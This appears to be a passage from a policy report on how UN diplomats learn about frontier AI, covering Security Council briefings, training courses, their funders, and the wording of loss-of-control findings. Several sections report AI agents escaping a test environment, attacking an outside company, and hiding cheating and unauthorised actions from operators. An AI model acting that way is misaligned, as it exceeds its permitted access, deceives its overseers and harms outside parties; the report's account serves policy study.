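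Members also have less formal options. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering outside the Council's official programme, on AI and disinformation in December 2023. Greece, France and South Korea hosted another in April 2025. On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. Even so, *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concludes that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. It proposes recurring briefings, which would make the Council less dependent on the interests of each month's president.

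### The four meetings compared

Four presidents convened formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026. Guterres also briefed the first three.

| | President | Outside briefers | Main technical claims | Main requests | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | AI is unpredictable and open to misuse; current systems have no real understanding | Reliable ways to test AI; a Council working group; human control of nuclear weapons | None |
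| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Current AI cannot really reason or plan; much about the scale of its risks is unknown | Rules that do not hinder open-source models; an international research institute | None |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi (Stanford) | AI may surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years; nobody knows how to make it reliably safe | Safety research, ways to verify agreements, "red lines"; shared public computing | None |
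| September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | AI agents have escaped tests and attacked outside systems | Incident reporting; common testing standards | None |

The technical claims went out of date quickly. LeCun said in December 2024 that current AI did not significantly increase threats compared with search engines and textbooks. Less than two years later, the Council heard about agents that had broken into a company's computers. Bengio's estimate in 2025 was five to ten years, but in 2026 Amodei said one or two more years of progress might produce a "country of geniuses" in data centres. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, complained after the 2025 debate that these technologies evolve faster than diplomats can reach consensus. A delegate who learned about AI only from one Council briefing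 a year would have struggled to keep up.

Many of the requests were also addressed to the wrong body. The Council does not fund laboratories, so it could do little about Choi's request for shared computing or Li's for a research institute. Yi Zeng's proposal was better suited to the Council. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. Three years later the Council still has no such group, and the Center on International Cooperation says the permanent members lack the consensus to create a dedicated body.

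No account of the four meetings mentions a draft resolution or a draft presidential statement, a formal text that all fifteen members must accept. The Council can negotiate language on technology when a president wants it to. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years in the same month as the 2026 AI meeting, after tense talks over references to specific groups and new wording on technology. France seems to have had a different aim for the AI meeting, where the four briefers had no draft to influence. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* described the main objective as drawing attention to the practical risks of AI losing control.

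### What the briefers told the Council in 2026

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting on 23 September. It was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The Scientific Panel published a thematic brief on the incident two days before the meeting. The Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a competitor of OpenAI that had had similar incidents, and a co-chair of the Scientific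 Panel.

Bengio, the bluntest speaker, said that agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating, and that these would be crimes if a person had committed them. The companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks, but they had no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their argument that competition prevented them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." According to Xinhua, he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc adds that he called for licensing frontier AI.

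Some of this went beyond what the Panel may say under its non-prescriptive mandate. A delegate who heard the call for licensing could easily have mistaken the co-chair's personal advice for a finding of the Panel's 40 members.

Altman said that the world could lose control of the future to AI, or that a single company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its views on others. He said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring AI capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another of new vulnerabilities. He said labs in San Francisco could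 not make the most important decisions alone, and governments accountable to the public had to shape them.

Amodei began with the benefits, including a molecular mechanism, newly announced by Anthropic, that might be useful in gene therapy. He then described two risks serious enough for the Council: people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons, and developers losing control of it. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common testing standards, a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, he promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but said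 that no single company could manage the risks.

Of the requests, the ban probably fitted the Council's powers best. In resolution 1540 (2004), the Council had already required every state to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from non-state groups. A comparable rule on AI would still need the support or abstention of all five permanent members.

Delangue, who spoke over a faulty remote connection, disagreed with the others about emphasis. He thought the biggest danger was unequal access to powerful AI. Attackers might have better tools than defenders, and a few firms and states might have far more than anyone else. He proposed more open-source AI and more transparency, including a requirement to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He warned against science-fiction imagery and "fear-based narratives". He also said that Hugging Face had used a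 Chinese model to defend itself because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This was one of the day's more useful details for diplomats because it suggested that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders.

### How governments answered

France and Britain largely agreed with the briefers. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation, according to The Siasat Daily's *Tech leaders to UN*. He urged governments to draw up rules together within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France also had to justify discussing AI in the Security Council at all. It argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which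 would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, called for rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to information about what companies are doing, and stronger defences against misuse. He said Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards a single set of global principles and standards.

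The United States rejected international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures, and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He told the Council that nobody could govern technology they did not understand, and concluded that the UN should help countries share best practices and build expertise at home, though the same point could have supported more briefings. On some practical matters he was closer to the briefers than he sounded. He said the United States was already working with frontier labs on testing and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’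 Push to UN Security Council* reported. They disagreed mainly about whether such measures should become an international obligation.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. But much of his statement was about access to the technology. He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", objected to exclusive technological blocs and promoted open-source AI. He wanted humans to keep the final decision in military uses of AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). Russia also favoured human control of AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus.

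### Could governments have written their statements beforehand?

Miliband's speech contains the clearest signs that a minister had listened to the briefers. In the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that the technology's founders have come with a "stark warning" and that governments cannot ignore them "because they are right". He repeats their point that preventing disaster cannot be left to companies, and ends by urging the Council to act on their warnings. He also picks up the previous speaker's remark about the Global South, so he was not just reading a finished script.

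His staff could still have written most of it a day earlier, because they knew who would speak. On 22 September an OpenAI executive had told reporters that Altman would ask for benchmarks and assessments of safeguards, and industry leaders had been calling publicly for a slowdown for weeks. The policies were not new either. Britain already had an AI Security Institute that tested models, and its prime minister had announced the G20 plan the day before. David Lammy, who spoke for Britain before Miliband did, had told the Council at its AI debate in September 2025 that "resilience" was the only way forward.

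Miliband's speech also omits the briefers' more specific proposals, including a ban on using AI for biological weapons, a common definition of an incident and the sharing of agent traces. Of the four tests for tracing influence, the speech passes on access, since he was in the room, but does poorly on wording and prior demand. The briefers may have made him more emphatic about the danger, but there is little sign that they changed British policy.

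The American and Chinese positions moved even less. Kratsios quoted President Trump's speech to the General Assembly from the previous day, including its rejection of a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and followed Trump in calling the technology "superintelligence". A year earlier the American delegate had told the Council that his government would "totally reject" centralised international control, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In 2023 China had called for equal access and more responsible technology companies. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that Fu Cong also criticised technological barriers and confrontation between blocs in a separate Council debate, on settling disputes during rapid technological change.

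Polite references to briefers are poor evidence of their influence. In 2025 the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, said that listening to the briefers had reminded him of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub. Hinton was not one of the briefers, and neither Bengio nor Choi had mentioned tigers. Lee's speechwriters had probably prepared the line.

The meetings may have a slower effect. The Center on International Cooperation argues that when governments repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates and UN resolutions, they make some positions harder to defend and may gradually help to form customary law. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that technical briefers supplied the ideas. Brazil's delegate used the phrase about weapons in the Council in 2023. Altman used it about advanced AI in general at the 2026 meeting, according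 to Xinhua, so if anything the briefer borrowed it from diplomats.

### Should company heads brief the Council?

The obvious objection to company heads is that they have an interest in the outcome. A large developer might ask for tests that it already passes and smaller rivals cannot afford. It might also exaggerate the dangers because they make its products sound powerful. Bengio acknowledged in the Council that many people suspected a marketing stunt, though he said independent experts had validated the evidence of dangerous behaviour. Chinese state media dismissed calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

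The case for inviting company heads, like the case for having company employees on the Scientific Panel, is that they know things nobody else does. Clark told the Council in 2023 that private companies had the computers, data and money to build advanced systems and would probably continue to define how AI developed. OpenAI can inspect its own agents and the test they escaped from, while Hugging Face, the target, saw the attack from its own side.

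The companies' requests give some support to both views. LeCun's 2024 briefing is the clearest example of self-interest. He said that open-source models would inevitably dominate and praised Meta's open model, Llama, which had 650 million downloads. He also asked governments to unify their rules so that they would not hinder such models. Delangue asked for more open-source AI, which would also benefit his company. Mandatory sharing of agent traces would place much of the burden on companies that build agents and would help victims of attacks such as the one on Hugging Face.

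Altman and Amodei asked for some things that could hurt their own companies. A serious reporting system would expose failures like OpenAI's in July and the four cases in which Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during tests. If states could evaluate frontier models, Anthropic would have to open its own to scrutiny. Clark had already asked for reliable testing in 2023, so Anthropic's request did not originate with the recent incidents.

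Other requests would burden them less. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would mostly restrict what others do with the models. Common testing standards could well favour companies that already employ large testing teams, depending on who writes the standards. According to the published accounts, neither executive joined Bengio in asking for licensing, which would let a government refuse permission. Amodei promised to slow down as much as necessary, but Anthropic would decide how much that is.

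Scientists can have interests too. Bengio asked for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and a year earlier he had told the Council about LawZero, a non-profit he had launched to develop such AI. He was recommending an approach to which he had committed his own work, though he does not stand to profit as a company might.

A delegate trying to allow for all these interests could start with the requests on which the briefers agreed. All four wanted better disclosure of AI incidents, although one ran the company responsible for the July attack, another ran its target and a third was a leading critic of the industry. Australia's prime minister strengthened their case that day by telling reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, three months earlier. The United States and China had already discussed a notification system before the meeting,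 so the briefers cannot take credit for that idea.

The claim that executives bring unique information is also weaker in practice, because much of what they told the Council was already public. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack, and Anthropic had published its four cases. Altman did say that OpenAI had once slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper. Diplomats considering a wider slowdown would want to know which system this was, what had worried the company and what persuaded it to resume, but the format gave them no chance to ask him.

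## Training courses and private meetings for diplomats

A delegate who wanted to question Altman about OpenAI's slowdown would have had a better chance in a private meeting than in the Security Council. Research institutes, charities and UN bodies run courses, lunches and workshops where diplomats can ask about anything they haven't understood. These events leave few public records, so it is easier to find out how many people came than what they learned or whether any government changed its position.

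### Courses for new and serving diplomats

Diplomats usually change posts every few years, so missions in Geneva and New York keep receiving people who have never worked on technology. The UN's Geneva office runs an induction for new arrivals. The programme for 28 October 2025 included a 45-minute session on "AI literacy" with Jérôme Duberry of the Geneva Graduate Institute (UN Geneva, 2025). In that time a newcomer can learn some vocabulary and get the name of someone to call later, but little more.

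The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN's disarmament office run an annual orientation course for disarmament diplomats newly posted to Geneva. UNIDIR also runs a Women in AI Fellowship, which teaches women diplomats from every region about AI and its security implications. Voluntary contributions made up 93% of UNIDIR's funding in 2025, and all five permanent members of the Security Council were among the donors.

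DiploFoundation, a training organisation set up by Malta and Switzerland, teaches mostly online. Its courses usually last eight weeks and have groups of up to 30 people, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Students and lecturers comment on the same course text during the week and meet online at the end of it, so diplomats can take part without leaving their posts. Malta pays for some places, and in 2023 its fund for small states supported 62 participants from 16 countries.

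The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) trains officials in security policy generally. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Switzerland supports the centre and 55 member states help govern it, most of them through their ambassadors in Geneva. Many missions therefore have a say in running a school that their own staff can attend. Some courses are for regional groups of governments. In December 2025, the Dutch institute Clingendael taught a four-day online course for officials from Southeast Asian countries, according to its *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026). Participants worked in groups on the AI risks facing their own institutions and how they could respond.

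Many courses with "AI" in the title teach diplomats to use AI at work. UNITAR advertises a two-hour session for Geneva missions, *Free Face to face Briefing on Decision Intelligence*, on how AI can support diplomats' judgement. The Geneva Graduate Institute has an executive course in which participants assess AI tools in simulated diplomatic situations, and DiploFoundation teaches diplomats to write prompts. These skills are useful, but a course can teach them without covering loss of control or how developers test frontier models. A long list of AI courses can therefore make diplomats look better informed about frontier AI than they are.

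### The Simon Institute

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, concentrates on frontier AI. It was founded in 2021 to help the UN system reduce global catastrophic risks, and it narrowed its work to AI in 2023. The fullest public account of its training is *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on Digital Watch, DiploFoundation's digital policy site. The institute has given a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva and courses in English and French for missions in New York. Its staff have also demonstrated AI systems live and briefed diplomats on narrower subjects such as compute governance, the control of the chips and data centres that developers need for large models.

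The institute also commented on successive versions of the Global Digital Compact in 2024 and made recommendations on the design of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. It has held workshops to support negotiations on those two bodies, and it privately advises individual officials. A diplomat could take one of its courses, receive its comments on a draft and call its staff for advice during the same negotiation, which gives the institute far more access than a professor who visits once.

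Philanthropists pay for much of this. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $1,461,194 over two years for the institute's general support, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. By June 2022 the institute had also received $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. General support grants let an organisation train diplomats without charging their missions, which matters to governments with small training budgets.

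### Breakfasts, lunches and events at missions

Ambassadors can more easily attend a briefing that starts early, because UN meetings generally begin at 10 a.m. On 5 February 2026 the United Nations Foundation, an American charity that supports the UN, held a meeting at its New York office from 8.30 to 10.30 a.m. for ambassadors, other senior diplomats, UN officials, experts, companies and civil society groups. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), the foundation's summary of the meeting, lists the ambassadors of Kenya and South Korea and Britain's interim deputy ambassador as co-hosts. Other ambassadors are probably more willing to attend when the invitation comes partly from colleagues.

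The participants talked mainly about how to run the first Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, whose members the Assembly would vote on a week later. They wanted the Panel to be open about its sources and disagreements, and the Dialogue to avoid long rounds of prepared speeches. The summary contained little about how frontier models work or fail, so an ambassador would have left with opinions on procedure and some useful contacts.

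Other meetings are smaller. Swissnex, the Swiss government's network for science and innovation, organised a closed-door, invitation-only lunch in New York with Denmark's mission. The programme allowed 15 minutes for a presentation, 40 for discussion and an hour for lunch. The founder of DiploTools spoke about how missions could use AI to track positions across negotiations. DiploTools develops such software for foreign ministries, so the founder could meet possible customers at the lunch, and delegates could get practical ideas.

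A mission can also convene a meeting on a subject it chooses. On 6 May 2026, the mission of the United Arab Emirates hosted an event on AI in Africa with the missions of Kenya and Rwanda, according to NYU Africa House (2026), a partner in the event. Ambassadors, UN officials and company representatives discussed how African countries could build their capacity to use and govern AI, and what the coming Global Dialogue should consider.

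The University of Oxford has recently begun to offer a more continuous service. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* describes private round tables and tailored briefings that are intended to give senior diplomats time to consider options before an issue reaches formal negotiation. Their instructions are likely to be loosest at that early stage. One of the lab's two directors, Lucia Velasco, is listed as the UN's lead on AI policy in the programme of an Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) briefing for parliamentarians.

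### Written advice, exercises and seats on a delegation

Written advice is free, and a diplomat can forward it to her capital. On 23 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which gives delegations recent facts about AI capabilities under the Dialogue's four themes. Governments received the report of the UN's own Scientific Panel eight days later, which left delegates less time to read it.

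Some experts offer help before a government has a position. *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), a UNIDIR briefing note, gave states background, points to consider and suggested reading for writing their national views for a UN report. Others respond to a draft, as the Oxford initiative did in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* while governments were negotiating the 2025 resolution.

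In a negotiation exercise, diplomats practise on a mock text. DiploFoundation ran one in Accra from 5 to 7 June 2024 with Germany's development agency, GIZ, and the commission of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. Twenty-two diplomats from the commission and ten of the bloc's countries simulated the UN's talks on cybersecurity, using chatbots and translation tools. Unlike a lecture on AI, such an exercise can teach a newcomer how to propose an amendment or find allies under time pressure.

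An expert on a national delegation works most closely with the negotiated text. The government that appoints her decides what she may say and which meetings she attends, and either it or her employer pays for her time. She may stay for a whole round of talks and can explain a bracketed phrase within minutes, while the delegate is still deciding whether to accept it. She gives up some independence because she works for that government during the talks. Digital Watch's fairly long list of the Simon Institute's services does not include placing experts on delegations.

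### Attendance, learning and changed positions

Organisers mostly publish counts of events and people. Even the "impact report" on a science and diplomacy summit from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA, 2025) highlights the summit's 90 speakers and more than 40 public sessions. The published figures are easy to misread because few of them concern frontier AI.

| Organisation | Published figure | Subject |
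|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR | More than 750 diplomats and policymakers in 28 activities, 2025 | International law in cyberspace |
| GCSP | 1,960 participants in 85 courses and workshops, 2025 | Security policy in general |
| DiploFoundation | 72 Mexican diplomats in online courses, 2024 | Diplomacy and digital policy in general |
| GESDA | More than 1,000 participants at its summit, 2025 | Science and diplomacy in general |

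UNIDIR's figure of 750 people is the most likely to mislead, because it appears in a report that also describes the institute's work on AI. Those people learned how international law applies to states' conduct in cyberspace. Some of that would be useful in a discussion of AI-enabled hacking, but it would not help a delegate judge whether safety tests of frontier models are reliable.

There is less evidence that participants learn from the courses. DiploFoundation's Policy Meets Tech series, for diplomats in Geneva from small and developing countries, comes closest to providing it. Participants rated the sessions highly and said the series helped them look beyond superficial policy debates. They may well be right, but people can enjoy a session and misremember its content. A short quiz before the course and again a month later would provide better evidence. It could include, for instance,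 a question on whether a model that passes a safety test will necessarily behave the same way in use.

To show that a course changed a government's position, a researcher would need to compare the delegation's statements and proposed amendments from before and after the course. The researcher would also need to look at similar delegations that did not attend, because the diplomats who sign up are often already interested. UNIDIR claims that its work in 2025 helped more states take part in negotiations as informed experts, but it does not identify a state that negotiated differently as a result.

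The Simon Institute had a more testable goal. According to Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a page advertising an event in San Francisco, the institute's main aim until September 2025 was to establish a scientific panel that both the United States and China would support. The Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, but governments had already agreed to this in the Global Digital Compact, so the institute's work on the design cannot explain why the Panel exists. The aim of winning both countries' support failed six months later, when the United States, which objected to the UN's role in AI, voted against the Panel's members.

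### Why small missions depend on outside experts

A British delegate with a technical question can ask her government's AI Security Institute. A delegate from a small island state may cover AI along with health, trade and human rights, and her government may have nobody who works on frontier models. An outside expert may be the only person available to explain a paragraph to her before the next session.

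There seems to be no public count of how many people at each mission work on AI, but participation figures give a rough idea of the gap. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report which found that 118 countries belonged to no major AI governance initiative, while seven, all developed, belonged to every one. According to the United Nations Foundation's summary, over 40 countries took part in early consultations on the Global Dialogue. The summary describes this as strong engagement, but about 150 UN members had not yet taken part.

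Small missions can still have important jobs. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, as a co-chair of the 2027 Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The other co-chair is South Korea's Jihoon Cha, who co-hosted the February breakfast-hour meeting in New York. If the 2027 Dialogue ends in a co-chairs' summary, as the first did, the two co-chairs will decide how to describe what governments and experts said.

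Training helps diplomats most when they can use it right away. After DiploFoundation's 2024 workshop in Addis Ababa, African diplomats asked for more support with the last phase of the UN cybersecurity talks. The organisation briefed those posted in New York online, then taught a session there in December, during the week of the talks. Delegates could use what they had learned the same day, while governments were still discussing the text.

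But a delegate with only one adviser has difficulty checking the advice. A large government can ask its own specialists about an outsider's claim, while a small mission may have to accept or ignore it. Small missions also lack more than knowledge. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, reports a survey of experts conducted for a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The experts named a lack of technical knowledge as a key barrier to acting early on AI, but they also named a lack of political priority, legal authority and shared interests. A briefing can provide technical knowledge and perhaps affect political priority, but it cannot give a delegate legal authority.

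### Who chooses the risks diplomats hear about

Whoever funds or convenes a briefing has some say over its subject. If small missions rely on a few organisations, and those organisations rely on a few donors, the donors' concerns could determine what many governments know about AI.

This worry has some basis. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations of $400,000 for the Simon Institute and $311,000 for the Oxford initiative that houses the AI Diplomacy Lab. It also lists $336,000 for The Future Society and $919,000 for FAR.AI, though much of FAR.AI's sum depended on matching donations. Twelve evaluators took part, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

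The Future Society and FAR.AI also helped organise AI Safety Connect, a meeting alongside the General Assembly in September 2025. Its co-hosts included the missions of Singapore and Canada, according to Electronics Media. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* recounts that Tallinn called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence at a later AI Safety Connect session. He is open about his views, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he dictated what the groups told diplomats. But a delegate who took a Simon Institute course, joined an Oxford round table and went to AI Safety Connect might think she had heard three independent opinions, when all three had links to the same donor.

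Governments that fund courses have interests too. The American mission in Geneva supported Policy Meets Tech, whose four sessions in 2024 covered cryptography, virtual reality, quantum computing and satellites, but not AI. UNIDIR argues that having a range of donors reinforces its independence, and it has taken the same approach with its new centre on AI, peace and security. All five major nuclear powers helped fund the centre, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). This mix makes it hard for any single donor to dictate the programme, but a subject that all five would rather avoid could still get less attention.

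Diplomats have little time for briefings, so the topics a briefing leaves out matter. In February 2026, according to the United Nations Foundation, governments consistently asked for the Global Dialogue to focus strongly on development, and the Emirati, Kenyan and Rwandan missions chose a similar subject for their own event in May. A small mission that hears mainly about loss of control may neglect issues its government cares about more, such as access to computing power or models that work in its languages.

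The organisers can fairly reply that a delegate can't request a briefing on a risk she has never heard of, and that a danger can be real even if a small group of donors was early to fund work on it. The Scientific Panel, whose named donors do not include Tallinn or Open Philanthropy, also warned about loss of control. It is reasonable to brief diplomats on that risk. It is harder to decide how much of their limited time it should take up, and the people paying for the briefings should not decide that alone.

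Organisers often respond by inviting a wider range of speakers. AI Safety Connect's 2025 programme included Bengio, Microsoft, a Chinese cloud company and ministers from Finland and Singapore, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. But the article quotes nobody who thought the catastrophic risks were exaggerated, and Axios (2025) reported that no American officials spoke. Because speakers from many countries and employers can still agree on the main point, inviting someone with LeCun's views would have given diplomats a better idea of where experts differ.

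Organisers could also disclose their funding in one line on each invitation. The grants to the Simon Institute are already public, but a busy delegate would have to search the donors' websites to find them. The line should also state the organiser's political aims. The Luma page praises the Simon Institute for its neutrality, and then argues that the West must "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check". A Chinese diplomat might want to know about that argument before relying on the claim of neutrality. Disclosure could be particularly useful with charities and universities, because delegates may be less wary of them. The experts whom Ebner and colleagues surveyed trusted academics and civil society most and companies least.

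Letting missions choose the subjects would probably help more than disclosure, which does not add missing topics to the programme. DiploFoundation's sessions for African diplomats show that this can work. But missions with little expertise may not know what to ask for. An organiser could use half of a course for subjects the missions request and the other half for risks they had not thought of.

### What private meetings conceal

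A private meeting can hide most of the evidence that the four tests for tracing influence depend on. The invitation may be public but not the guest list, and a published summary may report that participants "agreed" without naming any of them. Advice to an individual official may leave no public record. If a government then proposes the expert's wording, the compilation text will attribute it only to that government.

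UNIDIR's briefing note creates a milder form of the same problem. If several governments used its points in their national views, a reader could easily mistake one institute's influence for independent agreement. But the note is public, so researchers can compare it with what the governments wrote, which outsiders can't do with a private conversation.

According to the summary of the 5 February 2026 meeting, participants wanted the Scientific Panel to have clear rules on who writes and reviews its reports, and they praised the practice of making disagreements explicit. A week later, Britain's delegate made much the same request in the General Assembly. A British diplomat had co-hosted the meeting, and an expert there may have given Britain the idea. But Britain may equally have arrived with it and persuaded everyone else. The summary does not attribute these remarks to anyone, so an outsider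 cannot tell which happened.

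## How a technical finding becomes diplomatic language

A delegate convinced by a briefing still needs a sentence she can say aloud or put into a draft. Technical translation turns a research finding into such a sentence. Several people usually share this work, including the researchers, a press officer, perhaps a journalist, and the delegate herself, who may have to defend the sentence to colleagues who have never seen the original finding. The work involves five tasks.

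| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a term | A concept that researchers use in several senses | One sentence that every delegation can work from | The term covers a minor lapse and a catastrophe alike |
| Explaining a measurement | A number, its test conditions and its margin of error | A sentence in everyday units | The speaker keeps the number and drops the conditions |
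| Stating uncertainty | Probabilities, or disagreement among experts | Words such as "may" and "likely" | "May" turns into "will" or "must" |
| Choosing a comparison | An unfamiliar risk | A familiar industry or technology | Delegates assume AI shares features that it lacks |
| Linking a finding to action | Evidence of a problem | Something governments can do | One favoured policy seems to follow from the evidence |

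The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is a good test case. Published on 21 September 2026, it concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. It draws on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" that it may update, so a delegate who quotes the brief should note the date of her copy.

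### Defining a term

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026, the press release for the brief). The most important word is "reliably", because operators who stop an agent once, after several days, haven't shown that they could do it again. The "or" matters too, because under this definition a company that can switch an agent off but cannot constrain it while it runs has already lost control.

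The definition's weakness is that it covers both an agent that evades its operators for an afternoon and one that nobody can ever switch off. The Panel uses "severe loss of control" for the graver cases, but a delegate who copies only the definition will lose that distinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control based on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A drafter could use the idea without the whole scheme by writing "serious or lasting loss of control".

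The ambiguity showed up within a day. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), a Chilean news report, said in its headline that the hack "reflects" loss of control, but in its first paragraph that the hack warned of a possible loss of control. The headline is defensible under the Panel's broad definition, since OpenAI had not reliably constrained its agents, but it is wrong if the term means the severe kind. Two delegates could therefore agree on the facts of the incident and still disagree about whether loss of control has happened yet.

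The brief's explanation of misalignment is more useful to a negotiator. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length the passage in which the Panel distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and developers can often reduce such failures by making it more competent. A misaligned system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, and greater competence can make this worse. A delegate who says a misaligned AI "made a mistake" is describing the wrong kind of failure and may well support the wrong remedy.

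Some reporters made the opposite error and discussed the agents almost as people. Cooperativa and Infobae's *El ataque realizado con agentes de IA de OpenAI a Hugging Face* (2026) both quoted the Panel as calling the agents' conduct "maliciosa" (malicious). The evidence in the same quotation was narrower. The agents had written in their reasoning that the actions were unauthorised, and the logs showed that they took them anyway and tried to hide them. The two outlets also interpreted the same words about human-like consciousness differently. Cooperativa reported that the behaviour demonstrated that the agents lacked it, while Infobae reported the Panel as clarifying that the behaviour did not imply it. A log of actions can't settle whether the agents had human-like consciousness, and a delegate can leave that question out of her statement.

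"Control" has other uses at the UN. In the weapons talks, "human control" concerns people's authority over the use of force. On the day of the brief, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. That is an aim, whereas an inspector could at least begin to test a system against the Panel's three verbs.

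### "Safety" and "security" in six languages

In July the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had put the unequal effects of AI into "a shared scientific language", according to a Panel press release. But delegates work in six official languages, whose terms for the subject don't correspond exactly.

English speakers usually say "AI safety" when they mean preventing accidents and harmful behaviour by the system itself. "AI security" suggests protection against deliberate attack or, among diplomats, national and international security. Chinese (*ānquán*, 安全), Russian (*bezopasnost*) and Spanish (*seguridad*) each have one usual word for both. French speakers commonly use *sécurité* for either, but can also use *sûreté*, whose meaning varies between industries. Arabic has two related words, *amān* and *amn*.

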